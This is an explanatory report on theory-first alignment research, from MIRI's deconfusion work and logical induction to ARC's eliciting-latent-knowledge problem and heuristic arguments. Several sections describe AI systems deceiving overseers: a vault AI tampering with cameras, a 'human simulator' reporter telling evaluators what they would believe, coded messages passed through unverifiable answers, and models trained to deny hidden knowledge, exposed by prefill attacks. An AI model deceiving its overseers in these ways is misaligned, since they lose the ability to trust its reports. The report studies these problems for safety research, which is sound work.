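# Theory-first alignment research after MIRI's deconfusion work: heuristic arguments and the learning-theoretic agenda

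## Deconfusion research at MIRI and what it means for a theory to connect with machine learning

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what their users and designers intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames it as the question of how to create agents that behave as the user intends. Much of the research consists of experiments on existing AI models. A smaller group of researchers thinks that the field still lacks the concepts to state the problem properly, and that new mathematics has to come before the engineering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did much of the early work in this style. Two later programmes continue this approach. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group that Paul Christiano founded, looks for ways to deduce a neural network's behaviour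 from its structure. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents that could serve as a foundation for alignment.

MIRI's theories had very little connection to machine learning as engineers practise it, largely by choice. Whether ARC's and Kosoy's theories connect more closely depends on what counts as a connection.

### Why some researchers wanted theory first

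Most of the AI systems that people worry about are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, which can represent text or an image. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (replacing negative values with zero, for example), and passes the new list to the next layer. Large networks have many billions of weights, and no programmer chooses them. Developers start with random weights, run the network on examples, measure how wrong the output is, and shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, many times.

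Training produces a set of weights that does well on the training examples. Developers can read every weight and still not know what method the network uses. This matters because two networks with quite different internal methods can do equally well in training and then behave differently on new kinds of input. A difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is usually called distribution shift. More testing helps, but only with situations that the testers can set up in advance.

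MIRI illustrates the worry with evolution. *2018 Update* (Soares 2018), a strategy statement written by several MIRI staff and signed by Nate Soares, points out that natural selection optimised hard for genetic fitness but produced human brains that pursue things that only used to correlate with fitness. People eat ice cream and use birth control, for example. Gradient descent could likewise produce a capable system whose internal targets differ from the ones its developers trained it on. Evolution also produced these brains without any model of the process, so developers might reach very powerful AI by trial and error before anyone can say precisely what it would mean to aim such a system at a task.

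A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post about MIRI's first research plan, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety ahead of advanced capability. The commenter thought the two had to evolve together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. MIRI bet that theory could come first, which seemed more natural then than it does now because nobody knew what kind of system would turn out to matter.

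### From the 2014 agenda to deconfusion

MIRI announced that first plan in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, along with six supporting papers. MIRI later titled it "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from a second agenda. MIRI's page for *Agent Foundations* explains the heavy emphasis on formal theory: little was known about the design of future systems, so researchers should work on the basic concepts most likely to help whoever built them.

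Soares and Fallenstein sorted the open problems under three headings in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The longest section, "Highly reliable agent designs", covered realistic world-models (how an agent can learn about a world that contains it), decision theory, logical uncertainty (what to believe about the consequences of what one knows before working them out) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason reliably about smarter successors). "Error-tolerant agent designs" included corrigibility, which means that an agent does not resist correction by its operators. "Value specification" covered how to give a system the right goals.

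By 2018 MIRI had grouped much of this work under the name embedded agency. Textbook models usually place an agent outside its environment, with well-defined channels for observation and action. A real AI system is part of the world and smaller than it, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against each other. MIRI wanted a formal account of reasoning under those conditions.

Progress was hard to predict, even for MIRI's own staff. When they graded their forecasts in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), they had expected in 2016 to make little progress on Vingean reflection and significant progress on value learning and error tolerance, but the opposite happened. They added that a new grouping of the problems made their forecasts look better than they had been.

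All this work was meant to produce deconfusion, which Soares explains as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. When he was ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out coherent concepts that he could learn. Similarly, James Clerk Maxwell turned Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electromagnetism into three lines of mathematics that anyone could pass on.

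Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming" were as poorly understood as infinity was before Cantor. For example, it seems plausible that the Go program AlphaGo is no threat to the world, however much computing power it gets, because it reasons only about a Go board. This intuition relies on a distinction between reasoning about a board and reasoning about the real world, and Soares could not explain that distinction. A hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits seems to count as a model of reality in a way that a chessboard does not. Soares hoped that solving such puzzles would let the eventual builders of an aligned system see the problem clearly, but he did not claim that it would tell them how to build one.

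### Logical induction

Soares's own example of what such research yields is logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, presented as a partial solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. (Christiano and Kosoy both appear in its acknowledgements.)

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten. This violates standard probability theory, which requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so "1+1=2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. A perfect Bayesian therefore already knows all of mathematics. Real reasoners have limited time, and a program that tries to predict another program, or itself, is in the same position as the person who has not computed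 the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a market to define what makes someone's probabilities reasonable before the proof arrives. By day n, a deductive process, which can be pictured as a slow theorem-prover, has produced a finite set Dₙ of proved sentences. Each day, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share of φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a belief of 30%. Traders are computer programs that bet against these prices. On day n, a trader outputs a rule that turns the price history, including that day's prices, into buy and sell orders, and it must produce the rule in time polynomial in n.

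A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with Dₙ by propositional logic. That value is the trader's cash plus what its shares are worth under the assignment. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, which means it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

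If the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader who buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the sentence is proved, and after that makes a certain 50 cents on every purchase. That market is therefore not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the deductive process proves "φ or ψ" but never settles which, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost five dollars in total and are worth at least ten dollars.

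A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, and the treatment of self-reference depends on this condition. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". Shares of χ are underpriced below 50 cents, because χ is then true, and overpriced at 50 cents or more, because χ is then false. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its orders change continuously, there must be a price at which it neither buys nor sells. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once. Some set of prices always exists at which the trader buys only shares priced at a full dollar and sells only shares priced at zero, and neither kind of trade can make a profit.

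The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof gives the algorithm:

1. List all polynomial-time traders, and on day n take the first n of them.
2. Make copies of each trader with its losses capped at one dollar, two dollars, three dollars and so on.
3. Add all the copies into one composite trader, giving trader k with a cap of b dollars the weight 2^(−k−b). If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the composite could too.
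4. Search for prices at which the composite gains at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

The composite trader then gains less than a dollar in total over all days, so it does not exploit the market. It follows that no trader on the list does either.

Many properties follow from this criterion, and the usual proof describes a trader who would get rich if the property failed. For instance, the price of every sentence converges, because if it kept swinging above and below some value, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution. If a polynomial-time program can generate a series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to price them near one dollar promptly, however hard the proofs are. It assigns a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, provided that the digits are hard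 to predict. It also has accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs and, in most cases, trusts its future beliefs over its present ones.

The logical induction algorithm is impractical to run. To find prices, it goes through every finite table of fractions and checks each against every relevant assignment of truth values, and the number of assignments doubles with each independent sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time, since it depends on the order in which one lists the traders and the fractions. Better programming might speed up the search, but for any logical inductor, no computable function can tell how long it will take the price of a provable sentence to come within a chosen distance of a dollar. Such a function would let us decide whether any sentence has a proof. We could look for a proof and, in parallel, check for smaller and smaller distances whether the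 price was still too low after the stated wait. The price of an unprovable sentence stays some distance below a dollar forever, so one of the two searches would always end. But no program can decide provability for a theory as strong as arithmetic.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". Designers of variational autoencoders, a kind of neural network, can relate their approximations to ideal Bayesian inference, and Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that designers of self-reasoning systems might one day relate theirs to logical induction in the same way. They also suggested a small version that would use very simple traders in a limited domain and gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. Whether this version would learn logical patterns well was left as an empirical question.

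Machine-learning researchers do not use logical induction, Soares wrote, and "they're not supposed to". He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how a reasoner might in principle assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. That seems like a fair description of the achievement, but it is much harder to tell whether it brought anyone closer to an aligned AI system. Soares granted that one had to judge deconfusion mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations, which leaves an outsider with little to check.

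### MIRI's own turn towards machine learning

MIRI did look at machine learning. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which was to take about half of the research team's time. In the agenda, Taylor and colleagues (2016) asked what design principles could keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems became more intelligent and autonomous. They described eight research areas and two broad approaches. Value specification meant getting the objective right. Error tolerance meant designing systems that avoid large side effects and bad incentives even when the objective is somewhat wrong. They noted that many of the areas already interested the wider machine-learning community.

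The 2016 agenda was a list of problems, and it did not guide MIRI's research for long. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* divides the institute's technical history into agent foundations, from 2013, and an "engineering-heavy" set of directions from 2017 to 2020, with no separate period for the 2016 agenda.

In the "engineering-heavy" work that began in 2017, MIRI built software to test intuitions about deconfusion. It hired programmers and wrote much of the code in Haskell. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that could replace gradient descent and be transparent from the start. Soares thought that even great progress on the robustness of current systems would leave an advanced system of the same kind too opaque to align. He also warned that the new methods would not be able to do tasks like classifying cat pictures any time soon. MIRI kept most of the results private,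 partly for fear that they would help others build more capable AI and partly because researchers said they thought more freely that way.

### What MIRI concluded about its research

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the 2017 research directions, which its leaders had been most excited about, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling them back. A LessWrong post on the same update, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, quotes Soares's blunter assessment that the directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort.

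This verdict covered the work that began in 2017, though people sometimes read it as MIRI's verdict on theory in general. The same post picks out two pieces of theory as the most interesting research that MIRI had written up publicly that year. One of them is Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, the mathematical basis of Kosoy's agenda. In 2018, Soares had also made a point of naming Christiano, then at OpenAI, as a top researcher working directly on the core problems. So MIRI's leaders thought well of both people whose programmes came next, although each had reasons to work differently from MIRI.

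In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) gave a broader verdict, that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. This judgment concerns the time available and is compatible with every theorem in *Logical Induction* being correct. MIRI made policy and public communication its top priority, but its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said it would continue to support some technical research.

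### Five degrees of connection

A theory can connect with machine learning in many ways, from sharing its vocabulary to changing how a company trains its products. This report introduces the scale below to compare these connections. None of the researchers discussed here proposed the scale, and some would probably dispute it.

1. The researchers state their problem about learned systems, that is, systems whose behaviour comes out of training.
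2. Their theorems cover models or learners that machine learning actually uses, perhaps in simplified form.
3. An algorithm from the theory runs on a computer and beats a baseline on an artificial case, one that researchers set up for the purpose.
4. The algorithm works on trained networks.
5. A developer trains or checks a deployed model differently because of the theory.

The order is rough, because an algorithm can beat a baseline on a toy problem without any theorem behind it, and a theorem about real learners may never lead to an algorithm. The scale also measures how closely a theory connects with machine learning rather than the theory's merit, and Soares could fairly reply that Faraday's notebooks would have scored badly on a similar scale for decades.

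He did accept a version of the test, though. MIRI planned to resolve the confusion and then share its understanding with AI developers before they built advanced AI, so the theory would eventually have to connect with machine learning. He also wrote that if deep learning was already close to general intelligence, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. On that assumption, a theory that stays at the bottom of the scale would lose most of its value.

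The 2016 machine-learning agenda reaches the first degree because it is about learning systems throughout. Logical induction arguably falls just short of it. A logical inductor does learn, and it pools many simple traders in a way that resembles the ensemble methods of practical statistics. But the problem is about an ideal reasoner with a theorem-prover attached, which is a learner that nobody uses, and nothing in it depends on how training produces a network. To reach the third degree, someone would have had to build the small version that Garrabrant and colleagues suggested and show that it beat some ordinary predictor. In 2016 they described that test as still to be done.

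## Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a trained network to report what it knows

Unlike the work on logical induction, ARC's research began with the kind of network that people train in practice. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could get such a network to report what it internally represents as true, even where no human can check the answer. This problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), concerns trained systems throughout, so it reaches the first degree on the scale above.

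### A vault, a predictor and two reporters

In one thought experiment, a vault protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many actuators, which are too complicated for the owners to operate, so they train an AI to do it. The AI's main component is a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate how good the predicted footage looks. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

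Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, and the predicted footage looks just as good. Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible for the owners to install more sensors, but they did not want safety to depend on those sensors keeping ahead of the AI's plans.

The predictor seems to contain the missing fact, because predicting what a hacked camera will show requires computing at some point that the camera will be hacked. The owners could therefore attach a reporter, an extra output section that reads the predictor's activations (the numbers its layers pass on) and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were honest, the owners could reject every plan that involves tampering, even without understanding how the tampering works.

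They can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. For example, they might let a weaker AI run the vault, so that any attempt at tampering is obvious, and label what happened. They would then hope that the reporter stays honest on harder cases. But two different kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, and the human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

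| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft that people notice | Yes | No | No |
| A theft that no person could detect | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and reports the matching value from the human's net. The human simulator ignores the points and uses the human's net to infer the diamond's location from the footage.

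If every label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator both make no errors in training, so gradient descent on the training error does not favor the direct translator, which is the honest one. If a labeller is ever fooled, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

### Looking for the worst case

Christiano and colleagues worked on the problem through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy. A "breaker" then describes a way the predictor might work inside, and a bad reporter that the strategy could produce in that case. The builder has to find a new strategy unless they can argue that the case is impossible. The case may be very unlikely as long as it is coherent, so the builder can't dismiss it by pointing out that real networks are messier than Bayes nets.

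This standard is deliberately strict. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards and leave no time to develop another. They could also try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. They had no formal definition of "knowledge", so they restricted the breaker to cases where the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer about something concrete while the predictor gets the visible consequences right. That let them postpone the questions about agency and decision theory that had occupied MIRI.

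The builder's first idea is to get better labels. Someone who operates the vault herself knows what she did, so she can correctly label tampering that would fool an onlooker. But training on her labels could produce a reporter that draws the best conclusion anyone with human concepts could draw from the footage. This reporter would match her labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but gradient descent may acquire such knowledge far more efficiently than any process that people can follow, and ARC wanted a solution that takes few resources beyond those needed to train the original system.

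So the builder turns to penalties. The idea is to choose the reporter that minimises

error on the training questions + λ × cost of the reporter,

where λ sets how much the cost matters. Both reporters have zero error, so the cheaper one wins.

Suppose training penalizes the reporter's complexity, meaning how much it takes to specify the reporter. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator only has to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms. The breaker replies by making the predictor larger. The human simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends only on the human model, but the direct translator's may keep growing. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and eventually to the number of people in a room. Once the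 translator is more complex than the human simulator, the penalty favors the dishonest simulator.

A penalty on computation time is harder for the breaker to counter. The human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, and a bigger predictor has done more of this work. The breaker's counterexample has to assume that the training questions are fairly easy, so that simulating a person's reasoning takes a fixed amount of time while translation gets slower as the predictor grows, until it is the slower of the two. Some inference problems are very hard, such as reading an encrypted message, but both reporters may be equally unable to solve them. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less conclusive than the others and left open whether a clever choice of questions could keep the direct translator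 faster.

They also considered penalising a reporter for reading the predictor's later results, which would seem to favour honesty. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that tears some time later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator must wait until the predictor has computed whether the tear will reveal it. The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that he will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer "safe" before the honest reporter can answer.

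The report was hopeful about solving ELK, though none of its strategies worked. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that forced the breaker to come up with a new counterexample, and up to $50,000 for a sufficiently promising one that ARC had not considered. In a first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. It received 197 proposals in all. None won the top prize, but ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

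Most entrants explored approaches that ARC had already considered. Some proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task. The breaker replied that the reporter could pass coded messages through answers that nobody can check, such as those about the dark side of the moon.

Others relied on the hope, which ARC described as common among machine-learning researchers, that a system made honest while it is simple will stay honest as it grows, because each step needs only a small change to the reporter. This fails if the predictor acquires a second way of predicting. For example, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, can be predicted cell by cell or by following "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. When a predictor begins to use gliders, even slightly, an honest reporter needs a whole new translation at once. Adding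 a human simulator for the glider-based part could be a smaller change.

The contest did not produce a solution, and it left ARC with a longer list of counterexamples. Mark Xu commented under the results that after about nine months ARC had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had not hit a core obstruction. He thought there was still perhaps a one-in-three chance of a full worst-case solution. Another commenter considered the worst-case standard a mistake. Training data generally fit many different models, the commenter argued, so any solution must exploit some particular structure, but a method that has to work for every model cannot assume any such structure. ARC later gave up most of the approaches in the 2021 report, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

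### A proof that behaviour is not enough

ARC advised entrants to "open up the black box" because it suspected that no training signal based only on a reporter's answers would work. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of what ARC suspected.

They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes represent facts about the environment, the AI's decisions and its reward, and whose arrows show which nodes depend on which. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the readings, but the developers have no measurements of it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

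An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the value that the AI itself considers most probable, given its observations o:

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where P is the AI's own probability. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide, under suitable conditions, for an AI that is capable enough and in a position to guess Y correctly. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem sufficient. The trouble is that developers can only reward what their evaluator takes to be true, and an AI can learn to give the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator.

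If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that gets the most reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. The impossibility theorem covers the easier case, where the evaluator never errs in training but would err elsewhere. Honest answers and the evaluator's answers then earn the same reward throughout training, so a training strategy that doesn't distinguish between equally well-performing AIs may produce either an honest AI or an evaluation simulator.

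The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem gives no probability that training goes wrong, and in practice gradient descent finds some networks more easily than others. It also does not cover developers who use a network's internals to choose between networks that perform equally well. The argument is close to the one ARC made in 2021, and the paper mainly adds exact definitions and a precise condition for failure. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables. This removes the translation problem that ARC regarded as central, so training on behaviour alone is risky even without that problem.

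### Experiments on language models

Researchers have tried to extract hidden knowledge from real language models, which are networks trained to predict text. None of these experiments meets ARC's worst-case standard, and most of them were probably not meant to. We can still learn from them whether the problem looks easy in current networks.

An early method came from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They fed a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe on its activations. A probe is a small function that reads a single quantity out of a network, here the probability that a statement is true. If p₁ and p₂ are the probe's values for the two versions, training minimises

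(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second pushes the probe toward a confident answer. Training the probe requires no human labels of the correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites the result as evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it.

A breaker would quickly find a counterexample to this method. The probabilities a person would assign to "yes" and "no" also add up to one, so if a network represents both the truth and human opinion, the formula does not favor the truth. Christiano and colleagues had already considered more demanding consistency checks across many inputs. They suspected that a bad reporter could learn to pass those too, although they called their argument far from watertight.

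In later experiments, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues deliberately trained "quirky" language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. Researchers can train a probe on Alice's easy questions, which correspond to the cases the vault's owners understand, and test whether it finds the right answers to Bob's hard ones.

Researchers also used these models to test whether a detector can identify unusual internal activity. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks. A good probe should ignore which name is in the prompt, but EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports that detection became significantly worse when researchers added random extra names. If such a small change matters, it is hard to have much confidence in the same method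 on a network whose quirks researchers did not choose.

The best results on deliberately hidden knowledge came from a much simpler technique, the prefill attack, in which researchers write the first words of a model's reply and let it continue. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then compared ways of helping another language model, the auditor, to guess the secret. Prefill attacks were the most effective in all three settings, ahead of methods that read the model's internals.

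This suggests that training a model to deny something can leave the knowledge fairly easy to elicit. It is weaker evidence about ELK, because a human simulator is not hiding a secret that it would otherwise tell. If someone wrote the start of its answer, it could continue with what a person would believe. Cywiński and colleagues also chose secrets that an auditor can recognise once they come out, whereas the vault's owners cannot recognise the right answer when the theft is beyond their understanding.

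*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a training method instead of a way to read out answers. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight is, which varies across a range of levels. In deployment, they ask for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would approve. ARC had considered a similar idea among the prize entries. It objected that a model trained on data from evaluators 1 to N, each more careful than the last, may learn to predict how the data at each level are produced. Nobody knows what the model will do when asked for a level that this process could never have produced. The objection shows that the method can fail, but how often it fails in real language models is an empirical question.

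ARC posed the problem these methods address and raised some of the objections, but it would be an overstatement to credit its theory with the algorithms. So although the methods run on trained networks, they don't clearly show the fourth degree of connection.

### Why ARC needed a notion of explanation

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a different plan for the vault, based on why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond. Without tampering, the picture stays the same because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the predicted picture still stays the same, but now because the robber made a good copy. An algorithm that could check whether the usual reason still applies would catch the swap, without anyone having to label an undetectable theft or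 translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

Such a check needs a definition of a "reason" in terms of the network's weights and inputs, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not have an adequate one. Requiring a proof would be too strict, because nobody expects to prove, from the weights of a predictor that simulates physics in detail, that diamonds usually stay where they are. Statistics on the footage are not enough either, because the footage looks the same in both cases. ARC wanted a form of reasoning that could explain a pattern without proving it, and described an open problem about formalising such reasoning as central to its approach to ELK.

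The plan had three parts: define explanations formally, find them for the behaviours that matter, and check whether a new case fits them. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies the second part as the main technical risk, since there was no simple argument that finding explanations should be feasible. The definition still had to come first, because the search is not well posed without it. A formal definition might also answer the commenter who thought that no method could work for every model. If every behaviour that matters has an explanation, a method can rely on that without assuming much else about how the network works.

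## Heuristic arguments: estimates that are neither proofs nor samples

ARC's search for a definition began with *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked at how mathematicians estimate quantities they can't calculate, and asked whether anyone could write down the rules. Most of their examples come from number theory and physics, but they ultimately hoped to use the rules on trained neural networks.

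Running a network on examples is a poor way to estimate the chance of a very rare failure, and it doesn't show why a behaviour occurs. If a program outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, this is strong evidence that it nearly always does, and Christiano and colleagues grant that it is more convincing than a heuristic argument. But the outputs would be the same if someone had obfuscated the code, so we can't learn from them what in the program produces the 1s.

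### Why proofs are out of reach

A short proof usually explains at least partly why a claim holds, and it covers the inputs that nobody tested. But it also has to rule out every way the claim could fail. Christiano and colleagues illustrate how demanding this is with a frictionless pool table. Someone places 15 balls at random on the left half, and each starts moving at one metre per second in a random direction. What is the chance that most of them are on the left half after 20 seconds?

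The state of the table consists of 60 numbers, and their joint distribution quickly becomes too complicated to follow. If we treat the balls as independent of one another, we only need to follow the distribution of one ball's position and velocity, which are four numbers. The answer is then extremely close to 50%. To prove this, we would have to account for every pattern that the independence assumption ignores. For example, the balls stay on the left if they all happen to move almost straight up and down in separate lanes. In a much larger system, the patterns might include something like living organisms, so we would have to show that life rarely evolves there.

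Christiano and colleagues doubted that we can expect to prove even very simple properties of very small networks, and large networks seem no easier. ARC did support an attempt by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others to write compact proofs about a model's performance by first working out how the model operates. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* also describes the organization's own aim as combining an understanding of the network's internals with a formal check. This understanding would take the form of a mathematical object that a program can process, instead of a description in English.

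### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but a short argument suggests that there are. A random whole number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds for x and also for x + 2. We can't calculate the probability that both are prime, but if we know of no link between the two events, we can provisionally multiply:

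P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/(ln N)².

This predicts about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N, a number that grows without limit.

Every step here is ordinary deduction except the multiplication. Christiano and colleagues call that step the presumption of independence. When we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product, E[XY], as E[X]E[Y]. They don't claim the idea as their own, and Terence Tao had stated it in a 2012 blog post. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman found many arguments of this kind in number theory and computer science but little work on the rules that govern them.

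An estimate of this kind is always open to revision. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime, until we notice that one of any two consecutive integers is even. For twin primes, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime, but all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

Sometimes a revision reverses the conclusion. Under the presumption of independence, a³ + b³ = c³ should have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, though very few small ones (about three with a and b up to a million). In fact it has none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, and there are no small solutions to start from. The estimated probability that a solution exists therefore falls from 1 to 0. A heuristic probability of 1 accounts for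 chance, but it can still be wrong if there is a connection that everyone has missed.

Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously. Without formal rules, they couldn't check whether equally convincing arguments exist for false conclusions.

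### What a heuristic estimator should do

The hoped-for rules would take the form of a program similar to a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and either accepts or rejects the proof. The program, a heuristic estimator G, would take a formal expression X and a set Π of arguments, and return a best guess, G(X | Π). It wouldn't look for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess would depend on the arguments supplied. It would take a set of arguments because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, never settles the question.

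*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about the digits, the guess for each is the average digit, 4.5, so the guess for Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the guess for Y to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits are proved, the guess is 78, the exact sum.

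The 2022 paper lists six properties that G should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- Proofs count. If someone can prove that X ≥ 0, then there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at zero or above, whatever other arguments Π contains.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
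- If nothing in Π suggests that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)G(Y | Π).

The conditions on irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" for arbitrary arguments. The list still excludes some natural candidates. Suppose G always returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that we can prove nothing else about them. G then returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four quantities always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

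The list omits the obvious requirement that a valid argument should always improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the guess to 1. But if B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the guess worse.

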